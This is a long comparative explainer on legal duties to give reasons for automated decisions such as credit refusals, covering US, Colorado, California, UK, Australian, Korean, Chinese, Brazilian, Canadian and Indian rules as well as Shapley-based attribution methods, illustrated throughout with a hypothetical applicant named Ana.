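A lender's principal reasons for refusing credit can differ from the key factors behind the applicant's credit score. Suppose an agency gave Ana a lower score because of her high card balances, but the lender refused her because her income was too low. The lender would have to tell her both the key factor (her balances) and the principal reason (her income). Regulation B's commentary confirms that a list of key factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for a refusal.

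American law also assigns responsibility differently from *SCHUFA Holding*, under which the credit agency may have to give the explanation. In the United States, the lender must give the reasons no matter how closely it follows the agency's score, so it needs to get enough information from the agency to do so.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies to employers that use background reports, but does not require them to give reasons. An employer must send the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. It does not have to tell her which entry counted against her.

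### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In the first, from May 2022, it said that lenders may not use a model that is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. The bureau acknowledged that some lenders use post-hoc methods to explain their models, but noted that these only approximate the model. Lenders would have to check that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible with less interpretable models.

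The second circular, from September 2023, warned lenders not to treat the sample form as a complete list of reasons. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of what she bought would probably have to identify the behaviour that counted against her, because "purchasing history" would be too vague. A lender that turned someone down because of his profession probably could not give insufficient income as the reason.

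The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars had only interpreted the law, which has not changed. Under the statute, a statement of reasons must give the specific reasons for the refusal, with no exception for complex models. The commentary still requires the reasons to be accurate, and the appendix still warns against ticking the closest box. A lender that treats the withdrawal as permission to send vague letters takes a considerable risk, even if the bureau is now less likely to pursue it, because applicants can sue for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

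In November 2025 the bureau proposed amendments to Regulation B on discriminatory effects, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. These would not change the duty to give reasons.

### Colorado's act

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers lending, employment, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exemptions for many insurers and health-care organisations.

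The act applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Ana's score meets both conditions, and would still meet them if a loan officer made the final decision but gave the score real weight. The system does not have to use AI, but the act exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. A lender that calculated Ana's points in a spreadsheet for an officer to consider might therefore be exempt, although the same spreadsheet would fall under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive.

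A deployer must tell people in advance that it uses such a system, and it can do so with a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to give her:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it
- instructions for requesting more information about the system and the data
- an explanation of her rights to correct data and to have a human review the decision

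The act does not require the deployer to give the reasons for an adverse decision. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that a program's ranking of the candidates determined who got an interview. She would then know the program's role, but not whether her experience, her qualifications or a gap in her employment had lowered her rank.

If Ana asks for more information, she can find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used. She can also correct inaccurate facts, such as a wrongly recorded missed payment, but not opinions, predictions or scores, such as the score of 400.

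The deployer must also offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the relevant evidence and must not default to the system's output. He must have the training and authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. The act does not give the same information to the person whose case is under review.

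The developer has to provide much of this information. It must describe the system's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it, and give the deployer the information it reasonably needs to make its disclosures. The developer must also tell deployers about material updates, so that a lender does not explain a refusal using an outdated version of the model.

Neither company has to disclose trade secrets. A deployer that withholds information for this reason must tell the person but, unlike under the GDPR, does not have to submit the information to an authority or a court. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before he takes action, unless they violated the act knowingly or repeatedly.

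### One notice for two laws

Lenders were worried about having to send two letters for each refusal. In its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026), the lenders' trade association AFSA complained of duplicated requirements. The act already addresses part of this problem by letting a creditor send only the notice required by federal credit law, if that notice also satisfies Colorado's requirements.

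Ana's lender would have to add to an ordinary federal notice that it used an automated system and what role the system played. It would also have to tell her how to get more information, correct her data and ask for human review. These additions would take only a few sentences.

A refusal letter that meets the federal deadline will also meet Colorado's. The federal period of 30 days begins when the lender receives a completed application, while Colorado's begins later, when the lender makes its decision.

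### What the August draft would add

The act directs the attorney general to adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027. His first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, appeared on 11 August 2026. It would require much more than the act itself:

| Subject | The act | August draft |
|---|---|---|
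| Role of the system | Plain-language description | Also its specific purpose and the role of any human reviewers |
| Reasons for the outcome | No express requirement | Specific principal reasons |
| Score or profile | No express requirement | The score and the data behind it, if it was a principal reason |
| Inferences about the person | No express requirement | Each inference and the data behind it, if it was a principal reason |
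| Automatic refusal | No express requirement | The fact that caused it |
| Sources of data | On request | On request, with each source named |

The draft's wording on reasons closely follows Regulation B. It calls for "principal reason(s)", disallows references to internal standards and requires accuracy. If the attorney general adopts this wording, rejected tenants and job applicants in Colorado will have a right similar to the one that American borrowers have had since the 1970s.

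A deployer would break Colorado's proposed rules if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons why the system influenced the outcome. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that employers therefore could not use a hiring tool in Colorado if its vendor could not supply the reasons behind individual results. The bureau's withdrawn 2022 circular took the same approach to credit models.

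The draft is more lenient on credit. A lender that must send a federal notice would only have to add instructions for getting more information and an explanation of rights under Colorado law. It would not have to give the more detailed reasons that the draft otherwise requires. The draft would still matter to lenders when they do not send a federal notice. In one of its examples, a bank sends a customer's overdue card debt to collections because a system has inferred that she is unlikely to repay. The bank would have to tell her about the inference and say that it was based on her location, credit score and payment history.

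Under the draft, the human reviewer would have to be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, and could not use an automated system to help with the review. The deployer would have 45 days to respond with reasons specific to the evidence. The review could still be brief. In an example about a store credit card, the reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the applicant's credit score was too low and confirms the refusal.

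If Ana proved that one missed payment was not hers, her lender would have to repeat the decision with the corrected data and send her the new result, even though 440 points would still mean a refusal.

### The interim draft and the objections to it

The Colorado attorney general had planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft came out on 6 October, less than three weeks before the public hearing on 26 October.

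The United States Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed some of the revisions but objected to several remaining provisions, mainly the test for when a system materially influences a decision. Crenshaw (2026) writes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the interim draft presumes material influence if the output relates to the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. The August draft contained a similar presumption, according to the law firm Seyfarth. A deployer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

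The Chamber argues that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even if a loan officer studies Ana's file and refuses her for independent reasons, as long as the score pointed the same way. The Chamber is right that a good reviewer and an accurate system will often agree. But only the lender can show what the officer did, and the applicant would find it almost impossible to prove that the officer had followed the score. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly put the burden on Uber when it claimed that its staff had reviewed automated decisions.

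Crenshaw also asked the attorney general to confirm that the act does not cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, because these exercise no discretion. If the attorney general agreed, Ana's lender could argue that its formula and cutoff of 480 were exempt, even though they alone had decided her application. This would be strange, since a fixed cutoff leaves less room for human judgement than a recommendation does.

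The Chamber had several other objections, including these:

- Deployers would have to name each source of personal data, and the rules would presume that they know where their vendors got it. The Chamber would prefer them to disclose only categories of sources.
- People could obtain their final scores and rankings. The Chamber fears that this would help fraudsters and competitors to work out how a model operates.
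- If another company held the relevant data, the deployer would have 15 days to list every such company. The Chamber wants 45 days and a duty to name only the company that supplied the data directly.
- The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but this would not bind him. The Chamber wants at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear.

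The objection to naming sources seems stronger than the objection to disclosing scores, because a deployer may be unable to trace data through a chain of brokers but always knows its own output. Lenders in the United States already have to disclose some of the credit scores they base refusals on. Other business groups complained at the hearing about the timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

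Consumer advocates think the proposed rules are too weak. The privacy group EPIC submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and its counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing. EPIC called the rules a positive step, but Williams warned that many of them would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm. The groups had already asked the attorney general in July to close loopholes in the act itself (EPIC, 2026).

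In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who researches how people contest decisions, summarises her comment on the interim draft. She points out that telling a job applicant that an employer considered "employment information" gives her nothing to investigate. If the employer tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can challenge the record or the way the employer applied the requirement. The August draft would have accepted some very general reasons, such as "health condition information", as sufficiently specific. Regulation B has the same weakness, because a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without telling Ana that it has recorded only one year at her address.

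The August wording on principal reasons may change in the final rules. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the compliance date on 20 November, and it would be safer for deployers to prepare for that date than to rely on reports that they have more time. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) said that enforcement was suspended after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026, but that lawsuit challenged the earlier law, which the legislature has since replaced.

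### California's regulations

California regulates automated decision-making technology under its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. A business that already uses such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Unlike Colorado, California covers only businesses that meet at least one threshold. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business meets a threshold if it has annual revenue above about $28 million, handles personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

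Section 7001 of the regulations covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

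California's test is close to the one for human review under Article 22 of the GDPR, but much narrower than Colorado's. If a recruiter understands a ranking of job applicants, considers it alongside their applications and feels free to depart from it, California's rules do not apply. Colorado's act still applies if the ranking affected the recruiter's choice.

The regulations would probably not help Ana either, even though her refusal was fully automated and the regulations list lending. The California Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, including what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan. She would have to rely on federal credit law to learn why she was refused.

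A job applicant whom a program rejects without human involvement has a better chance of using them. Before the business uses the technology, it must tell her what the technology is for, which categories of personal information affect the output and how it uses that output. Afterwards she can ask for an explanation under section 7222. The business must tell her in plain language:

- the specific purpose for which it used the technology in her case
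- the logic of the technology, in enough detail for her to understand how it processed her information to produce an output about her
- the outcome, and how the business used the output to reach it

The explanation of the logic may include the parameters and the output. The business normally has 45 days to respond, which it can extend to 90, and it does not have to reveal trade secrets. California's wording is closer to the GDPR's than to Regulation B's, since it requires an explanation of the system's logic and does not mention principal reasons. An applicant could learn more than a short list of factors, but only if she asks.

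A business must also let people opt out of the technology or appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Employers do not have to offer either option if they use a tool solely to assess how well applicants could do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant could then get an explanation but have no right under these regulations to have a person reconsider her application.

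## Explanation duties in other countries

If Ana lived in London, her lender would have to explain its refusal even if she didn't ask. In Sydney, it would only have to describe its software in its privacy policy. Many countries have modelled their data protection laws on the GDPR and reuse phrases such as "solely automated", but the duties attached to those phrases vary a good deal.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

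The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

In the UK, the old article allowed solely automated decisions with serious effects in only three situations. A company can now make them on almost any ordinary legal ground, including its own legitimate interests, if it provides safeguards. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The regulator describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

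A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Ana's refusal would probably still count as solely automated if a loan officer signed every refusal the software proposed.

The company must then give her information about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The act does not specify what the information must contain. While the bill was before Parliament, a legislator proposed a right to a "personalised explanation" in Computer Weekly (*Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*), but the final articles do not contain that phrase.

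Ministers can change the details by regulation, with Parliament's approval. They can add to the four safeguards but cannot remove any. However, they can declare that a type of decision has meaningful human involvement, which would exempt it from the safeguards.

### What the UK regulator expects

On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles. The ICO interprets the duty to give information as a duty to explain the individual decision. Under its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a company cannot simply repeat the general description in its privacy notice.

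The UK Information Commissioner's Office uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. A company must give a concise rationale for its decision about the particular person, say how it reached that decision and describe the actual impact. It should also list the factors that contributed, and say whether it profiled the person and whether another company's data influenced the result. The requirements and the good practice overlap, since it is hard to give a rationale for refusing an applicant without mentioning factors such as debts or missed payments.

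In the ICO's loan example, the applicant might need to know which data the lender processed, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. If Ana knows that the lender counts missed payments only from the last three years, she could notice that it wrongly included one from four years ago. She couldn't find this error if the explanation mentioned only "missed payments".

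The company must give the explanation when it makes the decision. It also has two older duties, set out in the ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026). It must describe the logic of its automated decisions when it collects someone's data, and again if that person makes an access request. If Ana challenges the refusal, the lender has one month to act, or up to three if her case is complex.

The draft also resembles Colorado's in requiring a company to understand the rules or factors behind its automated decisions well enough to explain them. The Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* after the UK had left the EU, so UK courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it. This makes the regulator's interpretation more important.

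It is still a draft. The ICO's *Technology* page on planned guidance listed the final version for winter 2026, and the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still called it forthcoming on 13 November. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

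A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, and the UK regulator, the ICO, will take it into account when enforcing the law. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that evidence on AI agents will inform the code and that the ICO is still building on its older guidance about explaining decisions made with AI.

The police have parallel rules, which also took full effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act 2018, lets them withhold the information if, for example, it would prejudice an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

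### The human rights committee's criticism

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, thinks these protections are too weak. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee found that people often do not know that AI is affecting them, and that the large companies that develop AI have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers.

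The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants clearer law and stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), warns that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not meaningful involvement. The new articles already require "meaningful" involvement, but a rejected applicant rarely knows what the human reviewer did. If the company decides that its review was meaningful, it sends no explanation, and the applicant has no obvious reason to suspect that she was owed one.

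The committee called for an AI bill that would make deployers disclose their use of systems with significant effects. Deployers would have to give a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for" (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). This would tell Ana that AI had assessed her application but, taken literally, not why she was refused, so she would still need the data protection rules.

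The government promised AI legislation in July 2024 but had introduced no dedicated bill by the time of the report. Its reply to the committee was due on 14 November 2026. It had not replied by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and experts urged the prime minister to act.

### Australia's privacy-policy disclosure

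Australia's new duty begins on 10 December 2026. Min, in *The ADM moment*, describes it as a duty to disclose how computer programs use personal information in decisions that significantly affect people. The text of Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9 is more modest. An organisation's privacy policy must list:

- the kinds of personal information that the programs use
- the kinds of decisions that they make on their own
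- the kinds of decisions to which they contribute in a substantial and direct way

The duty applies broadly, covering a loan officer who relies on Ana's score as well as software that refuses her by itself, and the program does not have to use AI. But it requires the lender to disclose little. Her lender could write that it uses software to assess loan applications, and that the software considers income, debts, repayment history and time at an address and rejects some applications automatically. Every visitor to the website would read the same text, so Ana would not learn her score, the cutoff or what counted against her.

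A review of Australia's Privacy Act proposed a right to request meaningful information about how automated decisions are made, and the government agreed in 2023. The law that Parliament passed in 2024 did not include this right. Its only requirement for automated decisions was a duty to disclose their use.

The duty also leaves a large gap in the public sector, because the federal Privacy Act does not generally cover state governments. The Parliament of Australia's committee chapter *Automated decision-making* cites a 2024 finding that every portfolio of the New South Wales government used automated decision-making. Residents there have to rely on state law for an explanation of those decisions.

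### South Korea's two laws

South Korea has both a data protection right and an AI law, and the older right is the more useful one for an individual. Since 15 March 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has let people request an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. In some cases they can refuse the decision. The implementing decree requires a concise and meaningful explanation that covers:

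- the result
- the main types of personal data used
- the influence of those data on the result, and the other main criteria
- the procedure, including how the organisation processed the data

The organisation normally has 30 days to respond. It must also publish its criteria and procedures, so people get a global explanation without asking and can request a local one. Ana could also use the Credit Information Act, which is even more specific. Since August 2020, it has allowed borrowers to ask lenders and credit agencies for the result of an automated assessment, its main criteria and an outline of the data behind it. Borrowers can also submit information in their favour or have incorrect data fixed, and ask for a new calculation.

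South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. One of its principles is that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's final result. The operative duty is in Article 34 and applies to "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used for loan screening. A company that provides such AI must draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the results, the main criteria and, in outline, the training data.

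Both provisions apply only as far as an explanation is technically feasible, whereas in the EU a model's complexity does not excuse the deployer. The government also promised not to impose fines under the act for at least the first year.

Min, a privacy lawyer who works on South Korea, argues that privacy law will matter more than AI statutes in regulating automated decisions. The country's laws on explanations support this claim. The data protection rules define what explanations an applicant can request and when she must receive them, while the AI Basic Act mainly requires companies to have a plan for providing them.

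### China and Brazil

China's Personal Information Protection Law has applied since 1 November 2021. Under Article 24, a person can require an organisation to explain a decision that it made through automated decision-making and that has a major influence on her rights and interests. She can also refuse a decision made *only* in that way. The right to an explanation does not have this "only" condition, so Ana could argue that her lender must explain the score even if a loan officer also considered her file.

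Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent, fair and impartial, and bans unreasonable differences in prices and other terms between customers. It does not specify what an explanation must contain, so a lender could plausibly answer Ana with a short account of its criteria or with her full table of points. The article alone does not make clear which would be enough.

Brazil's General Data Protection Law, in force since September 2020, is clearer about what an explanation must contain but applies in fewer cases. Article 20 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that affect a person's interests, and it expressly mentions credit profiles. On request, the organisation must provide clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used. The person can also ask for a review, but the president vetoed a requirement for a human to conduct it, so a lender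 could arguably do the review by running Ana's figures through a second program.

Organisations can withhold trade secrets, but the data protection authority may then audit the system for discrimination. The audit could show that a model treats some groups unfairly, but Ana might still learn nothing about her own refusal. Brazilian credit law helps her more, because the Superior Court of Justice has held since 2014 that consumers can ask which personal information went into a credit score and where it came from.

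Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, would add a right to an explanation of decisions, recommendations and predictions by high-risk systems. Because it includes recommendations, the right would still apply when a human formally makes the decision. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which also had to approve it.

### When a court uses the AI

Similarly worded explanation duties can protect people to very different degrees, depending on what the system does and who formally decides. In *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function*, Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2026) classified the AI systems that courts use in the EU, Brazil and China by function, from ancillary tasks to ones with a large impact on a case. They then examined what each legal system would require a court to explain.

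In all three, the right to due process provides a broad basis for demanding an explanation, but it does not specify when one is due or what it must contain. Data protection and AI laws are more explicit, but Metikoš and colleagues found that they often exclude the functions with the most impact and offer little guidance on what an explanation should contain.

A program might draft a judgment that a judge then reads and signs. Brazil's Article 20 would probably not apply, because the decision was not solely automated. China's right to an explanation has no such limit, but the Supreme People's Court has instructed judges to treat AI output only as a reference, so a court could reply that the judge made the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not require full automation, and the Act's high-risk list includes systems that help judges apply the law to the facts. A litigant in the EU would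 therefore have the best claim in principle, although she may not be able to use it yet because of the delay to the AI Act.

### Two approaches in Canada

Quebec has one of the most direct duties to give reasons. Since 22 September 2023, section 12.1 of its private-sector privacy act has applied to any decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information. The decision does not need to have significant effects, so the section covers a refused discount as well as a refused loan.

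In Quebec, a company that makes an automated decision about a person must tell her it was automated by the time it announces the result. If she asks, it must also tell her what personal information it used, "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision, and that she can have the information corrected. She must be able to put her case to an employee who can review the decision. Public bodies have an equivalent duty.

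Quebec's "principal factors" resemble the American "principal reasons", but Quebec also requires disclosure of the parameters. Ana's lender would probably have to disclose the cutoff of 480 there, though it could omit it from an American notice. But Quebec's duty applies only to exclusively automated decisions, while the American duty applies even when a person genuinely reviews the decision.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not private lenders. It also applies to systems that only assist an official. Departments must assess each system before using it and assign it one of four impact levels. Under the original version, which took effect in April 2019, a department using a system at the lowest level only had to post an explanation of common results on a website. At the second level, people who were refused a benefit or service could ask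 for an explanation, and at the top two levels the department had to send one with every refusal.

Later amendments set out what the explanation must cover:

- the system's role in the decision
- the training data and the person's own data, with their sources
- the criteria and operations that the system applied to her data
- the output, with any information needed to interpret it
- a justification of the decision, including the principal factors

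The fourth and fifth items separate the score from the decision, a distinction most of the other laws leave to the deployer. If a federal department ran Ana's loan scheme, it would have to explain what a score of 400 means and then justify refusing people who score below 480. But the directive is an internal government policy, so she could not rely on it as she could on a statute.

In much of Canada, a private lender has neither duty. A federal bill that would have given consumers a right to an explanation of automated decisions lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended.

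### India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 contains no right to an explanation of an automated decision. Section 11 gives people the right to a summary of their data and of what an organisation does with the data, but not to the logic behind a score. If an organisation is likely to use data to make a decision about someone, it must make sure the data are complete, accurate and consistent. Under rules issued in November 2025, these provisions were scheduled to take effect in May 2027.

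Ana might still get her reasons under banking regulation. In 2007 the Reserve Bank of India told banks to give rejected loan applicants the main reasons in writing, whatever the size of the loan. As in the United States, the refusal itself triggers that duty. Employers have no similar duty to job applicants whom an algorithm rejects.

### The Council of Europe's conventions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, includes a right to know the reasoning in its modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+. Article 9 lets people request "knowledge of the reasoning underlying data processing" when someone applies the results to them. The explanatory report gives the example of credit scoring, where applicants should learn the logic that led to a yes or a no, not merely the answer. Unlike the convention's separate right to have one's views considered, this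 right applies even when a decision is not solely automated.

The modernised text needs 38 ratifications to take effect and still had fewer in mid-2025. It would require states to put the right into their own law, so Ana would normally rely on that law against her lender.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is less specific. States must ensure that people affected by certain AI systems can get enough information to contest decisions that a system made or "substantially informed". That wording would cover many decisions with a human in charge, but states have considerable freedom in how they apply the convention to private companies. The UK has signed but not ratified it, and the human rights committee wants the proposed AI bill to give it full effect.

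| Regime | Trigger | Content | Automatic or on request | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; under the draft guidance, its rationale | Automatic | 5 February 2026 |
| Australia | Program makes, or substantially and directly contributes to, a significant decision | Kinds of data and decisions | Automatic, in the privacy policy | 10 December 2026 |
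| South Korea, data protection | Fully automated decision with significant effects | Result, data types, main criteria and procedure | On request; general criteria published | 15 March 2024 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | Results, main criteria and outline of training data, if feasible | Under the company's plan | 22 January 2026 |
| China | Automated decision with major influence | An explanation, not defined further | On request | 1 November 2021 |
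| Brazil | Solely automated decision affecting a person's interests | Criteria and procedures | On request | September 2020 |
| Quebec | Any exclusively automated decision | Data used, reasons, principal factors and parameters | Notice automatic; reasons on request | 22 September 2023 |
| Canada, federal departments | System makes or assists an administrative decision | System's role, data, criteria, output and justification | Depends on impact level | April 2019, amended since |
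| India | None for automated decisions | None | Neither | Not applicable |
| Convention 108+ | Results of data processing applied to a person | Underlying reasoning | On request | After 38 ratifications |
| Framework Convention on AI | AI makes or substantially informs a decision | Enough information to contest it | Left to states | After five ratifications |

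## Choosing a method that can produce the explanation

Few of the laws described so far prescribe a technique, so a lender that owes Ana its principal reasons, or the logic behind her score, has to choose one. It can build an interpretable model or apply a post-hoc method to a more complex one. Besides feature attributions and counterfactuals, post-hoc methods can produce short rules or comparable past cases. Many are model-agnostic, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs and so work on any kind of model.

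### Reading the model itself

The explanation of an interpretable model, such as Ana's formula, is the model's own calculation, not an approximation of it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents a method for explaining complex models, but it also states that a simple model is its own best explanation.

Other interpretable models include short lists of if-then rules, small decision trees and additive models. An additive model has a separate curve for each input, and the score is the sum of the values read off the curves. It could, for example, stop giving extra points for income above 5,000, which Ana's formula cannot do.

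Whether people can understand a model depends on its size as well as its form. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can follow a linear formula in which hundreds of inputs matter, even if every weight can be inspected. A lender that calls its model interpretable because it is linear may still have to cut the explanation down to a few inputs, which requires a way to rank them.

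### Attributing the score to the inputs

A feature attribution begins with a reference point, often the average applicant, and divides the gap between that applicant's score and Ana's among the inputs. For a linear formula, Lundberg and Lee give a simple rule:

Attribution = weight × (applicant's value − reference value)

The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender compare Ana with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose that the two groups have these averages:

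| Input | Average of all applicants | Ana's attribution | Average just above the pass mark | Ana's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,500 | −20 | 3,250 | −50 |
| Debt ratio | 25% | −30 | 40% | +15 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | −60 | 1 | −40 |
| Years at address | 6 | −25 | 3 | −10 |
| **Score or total** | **535** | **−135** | **485** | **−85** |

Both calculations end at her score of 400. Compared with all applicants, her missed payments are the main reason for the score, and her debt ratio is second. Compared with people who narrowly passed, her income is the main reason, and her debt ratio is no longer a reason because those people have more debt relative to their income than she does.

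Lenders can also compare refused applicants with somebody who has close to the best possible values, which Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe as a common practice in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo. If that person earned 4,000, had no debts or missed payments and had lived at one address for ten years, their score would be 710. Ana's attributions would then be −80 for income, −105 for debt ratio, −80 for missed payments and −45 for years at her address, so her debt ratio would come first. Nair and colleagues think a middling value, such as the median, is arguably more reasonable. Comparison with an ideal applicant might not be acceptable under the Regulation B commentary either, because the results differ so much from those of the commentary's own two methods.

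The three rankings differ because each comparison addresses a different question. *Do not explain without context* (2021) shows this with one credit applicant, whose attributions changed when the comparison group changed from all applicants to those who had repaid their loans or those who had defaulted. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) warns that a mismatched group can mislead people who want to reverse a refusal, because an input may seem to have protected them. Ana's +15 for debt, for example, might lead her to conclude that she has no reason to pay down her debts, yet every percentage point she took off the ratio would still add 3 points to her score.

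For a refusal letter, the group just above the pass mark seems the better choice, since Ana wants to know why other people got the loan and she did not. Whichever group a lender prefers, it should choose one in advance and use it for everybody. Otherwise it could pick the group that produces the least embarrassing reason.

### Sharing out the effect of a combination

Simple subtraction fails when the effect of one input depends on another. This happens in neural networks and in boosted tree models, which add up the results of many small decision trees.

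Suppose Ana's lender deducted a further 60 points from anyone with both a missed payment and a debt ratio above 30%. Another applicant has no missed payments and a ratio of 25%. If we first change his missed payments to match Ana's, there is no extra deduction, and changing his debt ratio to match hers then triggers all 60 points. In the reverse order, the missed payments seem to cause the whole deduction. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players, averages each input's effect over all possible orders, so it assigns 30 of the 60 points to each.

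The general formula for input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The number of inputs is *n*, and the sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The value *v(S)* is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have Ana's values and the others have reference values. The right-hand bracket is the change in output from adding *i* to *S*, and the left-hand bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. For Ana's missed payments, the sum has two terms, ½ × 0 and ½ × (−60), which add up to −30.

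Lundberg and Lee built their method, SHAP, on this formula. It uses the model's average output, given the values in *S*, as *v(S)*. They wanted attributions with three properties:

- Together with the starting value, they add up to the model's output.
- An input that is absent from the case gets nothing.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes more, its attribution does not fall.

Only Shapley values have all three properties, according to a theorem derived from older work in game theory. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) objects that this derivation does not prove the theorem. A more practical limitation for a lender is that the theorem does not determine the reference group, so all three of Ana's rankings satisfy the formula.

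The computation needed for exact values grows quickly with the number of inputs. Four inputs form 16 sets and 20 form more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Nair and colleagues reduce the computation by comparing the applicant with one reference person at a time, which avoids the averaging in SHAP, and by using models in which only two or three inputs interact at once.

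Mixing two people's figures can also create an applicant who could not exist. For example, a credit card's utilisation is its balance divided by its limit, so changing only one of the three makes them inconsistent. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) replaces all three together as a block. But the lender cannot tell from the block's attribution whether to write "high balance" or "low limit" in the letter.

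Sudjianto and Burakov also measured how much the reference group matters for a boosted tree model. They simulated credit files and examined 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen first at random and then for being sorted most like the applicant by the model's trees. The leading reason changed for 32% of the refusals. When they kept the same 50 people but replaced the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data, the leading reason changed for 7%. The choice of reference group therefore affected the reasons much more than the model's errors did.

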